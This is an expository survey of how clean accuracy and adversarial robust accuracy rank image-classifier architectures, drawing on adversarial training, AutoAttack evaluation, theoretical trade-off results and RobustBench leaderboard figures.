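# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in comparisons of neural network architectures

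## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the network's parameters, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic. The architecture specifies what each layer computes, how wide it is and how it connects to the other layers.

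Researchers can compare architectures on ordinary pictures fairly simply, by training each one and counting how many test images it labels correctly. Adversarial examples complicate the comparison, because an attacker who knows the network can often change the label it gives a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Papers on the problem therefore report two numbers for each model. Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack. The architecture with the highest clean accuracy does not always have the highest robust accuracy, and either ranking may change with the way researchers train or attack the models.

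### What robust accuracy measures

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust models, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Computing this share exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack that searches for one damaging perturbation per image, and count the images on which the search fails. A failed search does not prove that no such perturbation exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

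Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the model labels correctly but that the attacker can change enough to get a different label. A model with 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 35%. A second model could have higher clean accuracy, say 90%, and still have lower robust accuracy than the first if its boundary error were above 40%.

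The set of permitted changes is the threat model. It usually consists of a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a maximum size ε (epsilon). Three norms recur, all computed on pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Since image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels.
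- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. RobustBench sets the limit at 0.5 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, use 2.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and Singh and his co-authors limit it to 75 on ImageNet.

These budgets allow different attacks. An ImageNet picture at the common resolution of 224×224 has 150,528 colour values. Under the l-infinity limit, an attacker can change every value by up to four levels. The l2 limit of 2 allows an attacker to change four values from zero to full brightness, or every value by about 1.3 levels. An l1 budget of 75 allows 75 values to change from zero to full brightness. A model that resists small changes to every value may not resist large changes to a few, so a robust accuracy means little without the norm and size of the budget.

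### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the correct labels. In adversarial training an attacker first alters each training image so as to raise the loss, and the network then learns from the altered copy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a min-max problem:

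$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the parameters, x an image, y its label, δ the perturbation, L the loss and E an average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

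$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

If one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image is 100 on the scale of 0 to 255 and ε is eight levels, the attack must keep that value between 92 and 108. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the value. A positive gradient means that a higher value would raise the loss. If earlier steps have brought the value to 107 and the gradient is positive, the attack adds the step size α, here two levels, and reaches 109. The projection Π then returns the value to 108, the nearest one allowed. Each step updates all 3,072 values in the image at once, and the next step starts from the new image. PGD-k means k such steps.

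Mądry and colleagues trained a widened residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7, starting each attack from a random point within the limit. The network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. As the attacks got stronger, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 56.1% with a single step to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with PGD-20. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that adversarial training with ten attack steps per image takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

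Zhang and colleagues proposed a different loss, TRADES, which keeps clean accuracy and stability apart:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities f(x) shift when the attacker replaces x with x′. It doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises any shift, including one away from a wrong answer. The coefficient β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, is the robustness weight. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and larger values give more weight to stable predictions relative to correct ones on clean images.

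The weight has a large effect on both accuracies. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small residual network, at ten settings of the weight. Clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy 26.5% at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 5. The architecture was the same in every run, so clean and robust accuracy depend on how a model is trained as well as on its architecture. If the weight differs between architectures, a comparison of their accuracies partly reflects that difference.

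### Why researchers settled on a fixed attack

For some years, researchers mostly tested their defences with attacks they had set up themselves, and the results were often wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven appeared robust because their gradients gave the attack no useful direction. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

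PGD has weaknesses of its own. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops moving. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

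- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on a loss built from differences between the network's class scores. Dividing one difference by another cancels their overall scale, so high confidence alone cannot flatten the gradient. This attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
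- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy measured with a single attack can be much too high. On one CIFAR-10 model, it was 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.2% under the full ensemble.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, and the gap was more than ten points for 13. The gaps varied enough between models to change their ranking. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, more than 20 points above the 47.0% reported for the model of Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it scored 36.5% and theirs scored 44.0%.

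AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model with 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which fell to 7.4% after they restarted Square Attack 30 times. AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more failures than the gradient-based attacks that run before it, a sign that the gradients may be misleading.

### The architectures that recur

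Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, so that each layer combines neighbouring values. The standard example is the ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to make very deep networks trainable. Each block of a ResNet computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, found that fewer, wider layers did better than many thin ones. In their notation, WRN-28-10 is a WideResNet with 28 convolutional layers that is ten times as wide as the original design. It has 36.5 million parameters. Early robustness research relied heavily on this family. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, every model in its downloadable collection was a ResNet or a WideResNet.

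The vision transformer, or ViT, drops most of this. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut the image into patches and process them with attention, which lets every patch draw on every other. DeiT often appears beside ViT in results tables, but at base size the two share an architecture. According to *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B and differs only in its training, which is adapted to smaller datasets.

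Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows and lowers the resolution in stages, much as a convolutional network does. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network modelled partly on Swin. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started from a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step towards Swin's layout, with larger filters and fewer activation functions but no attention. The letter after each model's name gives its size. The T ("tiny") versions of ConvNeXt and Swin have 29 and 28 million parameters, and the B ("base") versions have 89 and 88 million.

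Hybrids such as CoAtNet contain both convolution and attention layers, but the category is loosely defined. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* classifies Swin as an attention architecture, whereas Liu and colleagues call its design a hybrid approach. Singh and colleagues also combine the two kinds of layer by giving a ViT a convolutional stem, which replaces the step that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers.

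Liu and colleagues also measured how much of a model's clean accuracy comes from its recipe, meaning everything in training other than the architecture. A modern recipe alone raised the ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 78.8% on ImageNet, and the architectural changes that followed raised it to 82.0%. The recipe thus contributed 2.7 points and the redesign 3.2. Comparing the new architecture with the old published ResNet-50 figure would attribute all 5.9 points to the design, nearly twice its actual contribution. A matched comparison avoids this error by holding model size and recipe equal.

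### Ranking flips and order reversals

Rankings of architectures can differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a ranking flip, one architecture has the higher clean accuracy and another has the higher robust accuracy within a single set of trained models. In an order reversal, the leader on a single metric changes when researchers change the training recipe or the test. The figures below, for two architectures A and B, are invented.

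| Training and test | A: clean | A: robust | B: clean | B: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training, PGD test | 70% | 44% | 68% | 46% |
| Long training, PGD test | 74% | 50% | 72% | 48% |
| Long training, AutoAttack test | 74% | 45% | 72% | 46% |

After short training there is a ranking flip, since A leads on clean accuracy and B on robust accuracy. Longer training removes the flip through an order reversal on robust accuracy, as A overtakes B. The last row shows the same trained models as the row above it under a stronger attack, so clean accuracy is unchanged. The stronger attack lowers A's robust accuracy by five points and B's by only two, which puts B ahead again on robust accuracy and restores the ranking flip.

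One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both metrics and better on at least one. With long training and a PGD test, A dominates B, so a user who cares only about these two metrics has no reason to pick B. In the other two rows, neither model dominates, and the choice depends on how much clean accuracy the user would give up for robustness.

With many models, researchers often summarise the agreement between two orderings as a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's version takes the number of pairs of models on which the orderings agree, subtracts the number on which they disagree, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the ranks. Two models make only one pair, so in the table the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is −1, then 1,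 then −1. If a third architecture came last on both metrics, the first row would have a Kendall correlation of 1/3 and a Spearman correlation of 1/2. Adding more models that are weak on both metrics would push both correlations towards 1, even though the metrics would still rank A and B in opposite orders. Neither version accounts for the size of the accuracy gaps, so a swap between models a tenth of a point apart counts as much as one between models ten points apart.

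Published results show the same patterns. Zhang and colleagues used TRADES to train both the ResNet-18 and the much larger WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. At a robustness weight of 1, the WRN-34-10 had 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, so it dominated the ResNet-18, which had 87.0% and 44.7%. At a weight of 6, the WRN-34-10 had 84.9% and 56.6%. That model has lower clean accuracy but higher robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 trained at a weight of 1, and this ranking flip comes entirely from the difference in weight.

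In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the clean-accuracy ranking of two networks changed with training length. They trained ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet with its usual patch stem and with a convolutional stem, starting both versions from networks already trained on clean images. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with heavy data augmentation, the patch version had 71.0% clean and 46.5% robust accuracy, against 69.1% and 47.5% for the convolutional version, so the ranking flipped between clean and robust accuracy. After 300 epochs, the convolutional version led on both, with 72.7% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy against 72.4% and 48.6%. However, its 0.3-point lead in clean accuracy amounts to 15 images in a test set of 5,000.

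## Theory: why the two accuracies can order models differently

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, describe the images that count towards robust accuracy as the overlap of two sets: the correctly classified ones and the stable ones, whose label the attacker cannot change. As shares of the test set, this gives a product:

$$R = C \times S$$

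Here R is robust accuracy, C is clean accuracy and S is the survival share, meaning the share of correct predictions that survive the attack. (Wu and colleagues' own measure of stability also counts wrong predictions that stay the same, so it differs slightly from S.)

### The condition for a ranking flip

Suppose model A has higher clean accuracy than model B. The ranking flips on robust accuracy if B's advantage in survival is larger, as a ratio, than A's advantage in clean accuracy:

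$$\frac{S_B}{S_A} > \frac{C_A}{C_B}$$

Suppose model A has 85% clean accuracy and a survival share of 64%, meaning that 64% of the inputs it classifies correctly stay correct under attack. Its robust accuracy is then 54.4%. If model B has 82% clean accuracy and a survival share of 67%, its robust accuracy is 54.9%, so B ranks above A on robust accuracy but below it on clean accuracy. B's three-point lead in survival share outweighs A's three-point lead in clean accuracy because three points are a larger fraction of 64 than of 82. B would match A's robust accuracy at a survival share of 66.3%.

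Splitting robust error into natural and boundary error gives the same condition as a sum. Boundary error equals C(1 − S), which is 30.6% for A and 27.1% for B. B's natural error is three points higher than A's, but its boundary error is 3.5 points lower, so its robust accuracy is half a point higher.

A high survival share is easy to get on its own, since a model that gives every image the same label has a survival share of 100%. Zhang and colleagues use such a model in an example where the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has 100% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker who can move any input by ε can always reach the next stripe. A classifier that labels every input positive has 50% clean and robust accuracy. The best solution under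 the TRADES loss approaches the striped classifier as the robustness weight goes to zero, and the constant classifier as the weight grows.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the underlying trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy results from it. In their experiments, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower stability than narrower networks trained at the same robustness weight.

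### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known theoretical example of a conflict between the two accuracies comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The reliable feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features are independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, of the order of 1/√d.

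With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations.

The attacker may change every feature by up to ε. If ε is 0.06, twice η, the attacker can move the average from around 0.03 to around −0.03, so that its sign indicates the wrong label almost every time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so no change smaller than 1 can alter its sign.

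| Classifier | Clean | Robust, ε = 0.01 | Robust, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of weak features | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.1% |

Even in this simple task, whether the ranking flips depends on the size of the attack. It flips at ε = 0.06 but not at ε = 0.01, because at 0.01 the average still lies two standard deviations on the correct side. The flip starts at an ε of about 0.014.

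Tsipras and colleagues prove a bound for every possible classifier on this task. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an l-infinity attacker with ε ≥ 2η

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The proof uses an attacker with ε = 2η, who can give the weak features exactly the distribution they have under the opposite label. Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose reliable feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on clean inputs whose reliable feature is wrong. Its clean error is pe₁ + (1 − p)e₂. After the attack, an input whose reliable feature is right has the same distribution as a clean input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier therefore labels the attacked input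 correctly at the rate it mislabels such clean inputs, which is e₂. Similarly, it labels attacked inputs whose reliable feature is wrong correctly at rate e₁. Its accuracy under attack is therefore pe₂ + (1 − p)e₁. When clean error is at most δ, this sum is largest if e₁ = 0, which gives the bound.

The bound applies to any architecture, but it holds only if there is a reliable feature that is sometimes wrong (p < 1) and the attack size is at least 2η. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy may fall far short of 76% robust accuracy, and a model with lower clean accuracy is not guaranteed to have higher robust accuracy.

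Training alone can determine which features a model uses. For a linear classifier on this task, with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes both accuracies equal to p. They also trained the same ResNet architecture on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each model at 8/255. Ordinary training gave 92.2% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy, training on a mixture of clean and attacked images gave 84.7% and 37.6%, and training on attacked images alone gave 79.6% and 41.9%. In every pair of these models, the one with higher clean accuracy has lower robust accuracy, even though the architecture is the same.

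### Does the conflict lie in the data or in the classifier?

In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can do very well on both metrics. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives tasks where such a classifier exists but is too complex for the class of models in use. In one of them, each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the attacker may change each feature by 0.5. With n = 10,000, the sum of the features has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign matches y 97.7% of the time. An attacker can shift the sum by 5,000, which reduces robust accuracy to almost zero. A classifier that uses only one feature scores 51% on both metrics, so these two linear classifiers rank in opposite orders on clean and robust accuracy.

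A third classifier rounds every feature to −1 or +1 before adding them up. Rounding removes the perturbation, so this classifier has 97.7% accuracy on both metrics and dominates the other two. Adding the rounding step is a change of architecture, though a much simpler one than replacing a ConvNeXt with a Swin. In another of Nakkiran's tasks, robustness takes far more than a rounding step, because a robust classifier needs exponentially more computation than an accurate one.

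Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, ask whether real images resemble these tasks. They call data r-separated if examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data they construct a classifier with 100% accuracy on both metrics for attacks smaller than r. The classifier picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from the others. An attack that moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the predicted label does not change.

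Yang and colleagues then measured the distances between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the l-infinity norm, so r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack limit of 0.031. In the other three datasets, r also exceeded the attack limit, though in two of them only after a handful of duplicate or very noisy images were excluded. By contrast, the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task overlap, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and normal variables can take any value.

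This is good evidence that standard benchmarks don't force a trade-off at the usual attack sizes, but weaker evidence that a network can be trained to avoid one. The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and building their classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class. Network size may also be an obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, even for well-separated data, a network may need to be exponentially large to reach low robust test error, though the required size is much smaller if the data have few intrinsic dimensions.

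Yang and colleagues blame training methods that generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean images fell much less, from 99.8% in training to 83.5% in testing. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that, in a simplified setting, adversarial training converges to networks that generalise on clean images but not on attacked ones.

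Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped in some of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. With TRADES at a weight of 6, it raised clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7% and robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 48.6% to 52.3%. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 43.5% to 43.1%, so which version of the network ranked higher depended on the accuracy used.

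### Limited data as a cause

A trade-off can also appear when a perfect classifier exists and the model can represent it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show this for linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. They assume that the method picks the smallest weights that fit the training data.

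Suppose there are three inputs and the true output equals the first, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 0). If the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 0, the smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 0). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (½, ½, 0), which wrongly give the second input a weight of ½. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the mean squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75, so a correctly labelled example has made the model worse. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples and can do harm in the same way. The harm disappears once the examples span all three directions, because the weights are then exact.

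Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite pattern, in which adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when examples were few, particularly on handwritten digits, but reduced it as data increased. The findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent theoretical work in which, for weak attacks, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks.

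Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second model then trains adversarially on both sets. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that this lowers robust error at no cost in clean error. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, using a WRN-28-10 and a 20-step attack:

| Training | Clean | Robust |
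|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both accuracies under both methods and narrowed the gaps between the methods, but adversarial training still had the higher clean accuracy and TRADES the higher robust accuracy. More data can therefore improve every model in a comparison while the two accuracies continue to rank the models differently.

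### Theory from 2026

Recent work supports Nakkiran's point about flexible classifiers, at least in the limit. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. They prove that the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a distance of order √ε of the boundary of the most accurate one, or of order ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. When attacks are small, the most accurate classifier therefore needs only small changes to become the best robust one. For finite data, however, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images and an ε of 8/255, that number would have thousands of digits.

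Two other papers analyse transformers. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers a transformer with simplified attention that learns each new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its parameters. The two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The best weights for clean and for robust accuracy are, respectively,

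$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ grows with the size of the attack. Adding τ reduces the relative weight of directions with little variance, which are informative on clean data but easy to attack. If μ lies along directions that all have the same variance, the two sets of weights point the same way and there is no conflict. Otherwise they differ, and adversarial training costs clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Limited data thus cannot be the only cause of the trade-off when classes overlap, as these do. Architecture enters through depth: Kumano proves that the transformer can approach the lowest possible robust error if it has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances along μ.

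Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, come closer to the networks in published comparisons. Their model is a small vision transformer with ordinary softmax attention and a fixed output layer. One patch of each image carries a signal of strength ‖μ‖ and the others contain noise. What adversarial training does depends on the size τ of the perturbation allowed per patch:

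- If τ is well below ‖μ‖, the attention layer learns to pick out the signal, much as in ordinary training.
- If τ is closer to ‖μ‖, attention stays almost uniform across patches and the transformer behaves like a linear model. Training then takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches, and it needs more data or a stronger signal.
- If τ is at least ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

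In the first two cases, Zhang, Ding and colleagues derive upper bounds on both errors:

$$\text{clean error}\le e^{-k},\qquad \text{robust error}\le e^{-k(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2}$$

where k grows with the ratio of signal to noise. When τ is half of ‖μ‖, the exponent falls to a quarter of its size, so a clean bound of 0.01% corresponds to a robust bound of 10%. Both bounds improve together as k grows, so they give no reason to expect a ranking flip. The result on training time matters more for comparisons, because a short schedule could penalise a transformer whose attention has stopped learning. Zhang, Ding and colleagues compare their training times with earlier theory for convolutional networks, but not the accuracies of the two kinds of network under the same conditions.

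None of these results predicts how two real architectures will rank. Applying the flip condition to a ConvNeXt and a Swin requires the clean accuracy and survival share of each trained model, which no current theory can predict for networks of that size. The proofs show that ranking flips are possible, and in some tasks unavoidable between certain classifiers, but how often they occur among the architectures people use has to be measured.

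## Leaderboards and published tables

Leaderboards and the results tables in papers are the most accessible record of how trained models rank on clean and adversarial accuracy. Most of them compare models with different training recipes, so a difference between two architectures may come from the training.

### An early table of undefended models

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers that had received only ordinary training. They measured how large a perturbation the attacks needed, because robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limits is close to zero for all such models and so cannot rank them. For example, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 that Croce and colleagues list for reference has 76.5% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. As classification error fell, the required perturbation size shrank linearly with the logarithm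 of the error, so more accurate networks were generally easier to fool. Architecture affected robustness more than model size did.

Among the best adversarially trained models, by contrast, those with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust. For the first ten models in Croce and colleagues' ImageNet table, the Kendall correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.69. Much of this correlation comes from model size, since each of the seven large networks beats all three base-sized ones on both accuracies. Counting only pairs of similar size, the correlation falls to 0.42.

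### How RobustBench reports a model

In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues exclude models whose output has zero gradient with respect to the input, models with a random component, and models that run an optimisation each time they classify an image. These defences can make gradient-based attacks fail, and no standard test works reliably on them. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on the models they accept instead of relying on the submitters' figures.

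Each entry on RobustBench shows clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure any attack has produced. Other columns show the architecture, the place of publication, whether the AutoAttack result may be unreliable and whether training used extra data. RobustBench ranks entries by best known robust accuracy alone, so the two CIFAR-10 models with the highest clean accuracy, 95.23% and 95.19%, rank eighth and sixth respectively. Both combine a robust network with an ordinary one. An ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, with 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, ranks last.

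The table has no columns for epochs, attack steps during training, the robustness weight, the optimiser, the initialisation or the amount of tuning. Notes under some titles give other details, such as the use of an ensemble or a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255.

RobustBench's extra-data column does not count synthetic images. The leading CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set contains, but it is marked as using no extra data, with the generated images recorded in a note. Croce and colleagues introduced the column because extra data gives "a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". For example, one paper's WRN-70-16 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 85.3% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy without extra data, and 91.1% and 65.9% with it.

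In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model was a WRN-94-16, with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-100 model was a WRN-70-16, with 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. In Croce and colleagues' table of downloadable ImageNet models, a Swin-L is first, with 78.6% clean and 59.7% robust accuracy.

The top-ranked model on a leaderboard is the best of those listed, but not necessarily the best published. Neither CIFAR leaderboard has an entry from later than 2024. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images. That is more than 11 points above the Swin-L, but Croce and colleagues' table doesn't include the model.

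### One architecture in many places

Architectures that appear on the leaderboard several times give a rough idea of how much the training recipe matters. The most useful example is WRN-28-10, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 54.9% to 67.7%, excluding entries below 50%, most of which are defences that AutoAttack largely broke. This range of almost 13 points is more than twice the six-point gap between the best WRN-28-10 and the leading WRN-94-16. Extra images account for some of the range, and changes to the loss and other parts of the recipe may account for the rest.

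Two of these WRN-28-10 models also rank in opposite orders on clean and robust accuracy. One has 92.2% clean and 67.7% robust accuracy, and the other has 93.7% and 63.9%. The first used 20 million synthetic images and the second 10 million, and they come from papers that propose different training methods. If the two models had been listed with different architectures, a reader might easily have attributed the reversal to architecture.

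A larger architecture does not always rank higher. A PreActResNet-18, a slightly rearranged ResNet-18, reaches 87.4% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy after training with 100 million synthetic images. Both figures are higher than those of the much larger WRN-70-16 trained without extra data.

Models from different architecture families can also rank differently on clean and robust accuracy. XCiT-L12, a transformer with a modified form of attention, has higher clean accuracy than a WideResNet, WRN-34-20 (91.7% vs. 86.1%), but slightly lower robust accuracy (57.6% vs. 58.1%). However, RobustBench lists extra training data for the XCiT and none for the WideResNet, so the comparison doesn't show which design makes better use of the same training.

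### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench includes an ordinarily trained model only as a single reference point, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy each architecture lost. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained reference model from that of the robust model, so a negative gap means the robust model is less accurate on clean images.

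The size of the gap depends heavily on the reference. Bunzel takes several references from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results: the best ordinary model, the median model and the median of the top ten. He computes each with and without models that used extra data, and adds the best model available by the year the robust model appeared. He also looks up the ordinary accuracy of each robust model's own architecture. When he cannot find a published figure for the exact architecture, he uses the figure for a related one.

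| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean | Mean robust | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap, direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
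| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The gap in clean accuracy between an adversarially trained model and the best reference model reflects differences in architecture, size and data as well as the effect of adversarial training. On ImageNet, for instance, the best reference model has 91.0% accuracy and the median one 82.6%, a difference large enough to double the apparent loss from adversarial training. Matching models by year changes almost nothing, because the best reference models appeared early and remained the most accurate.

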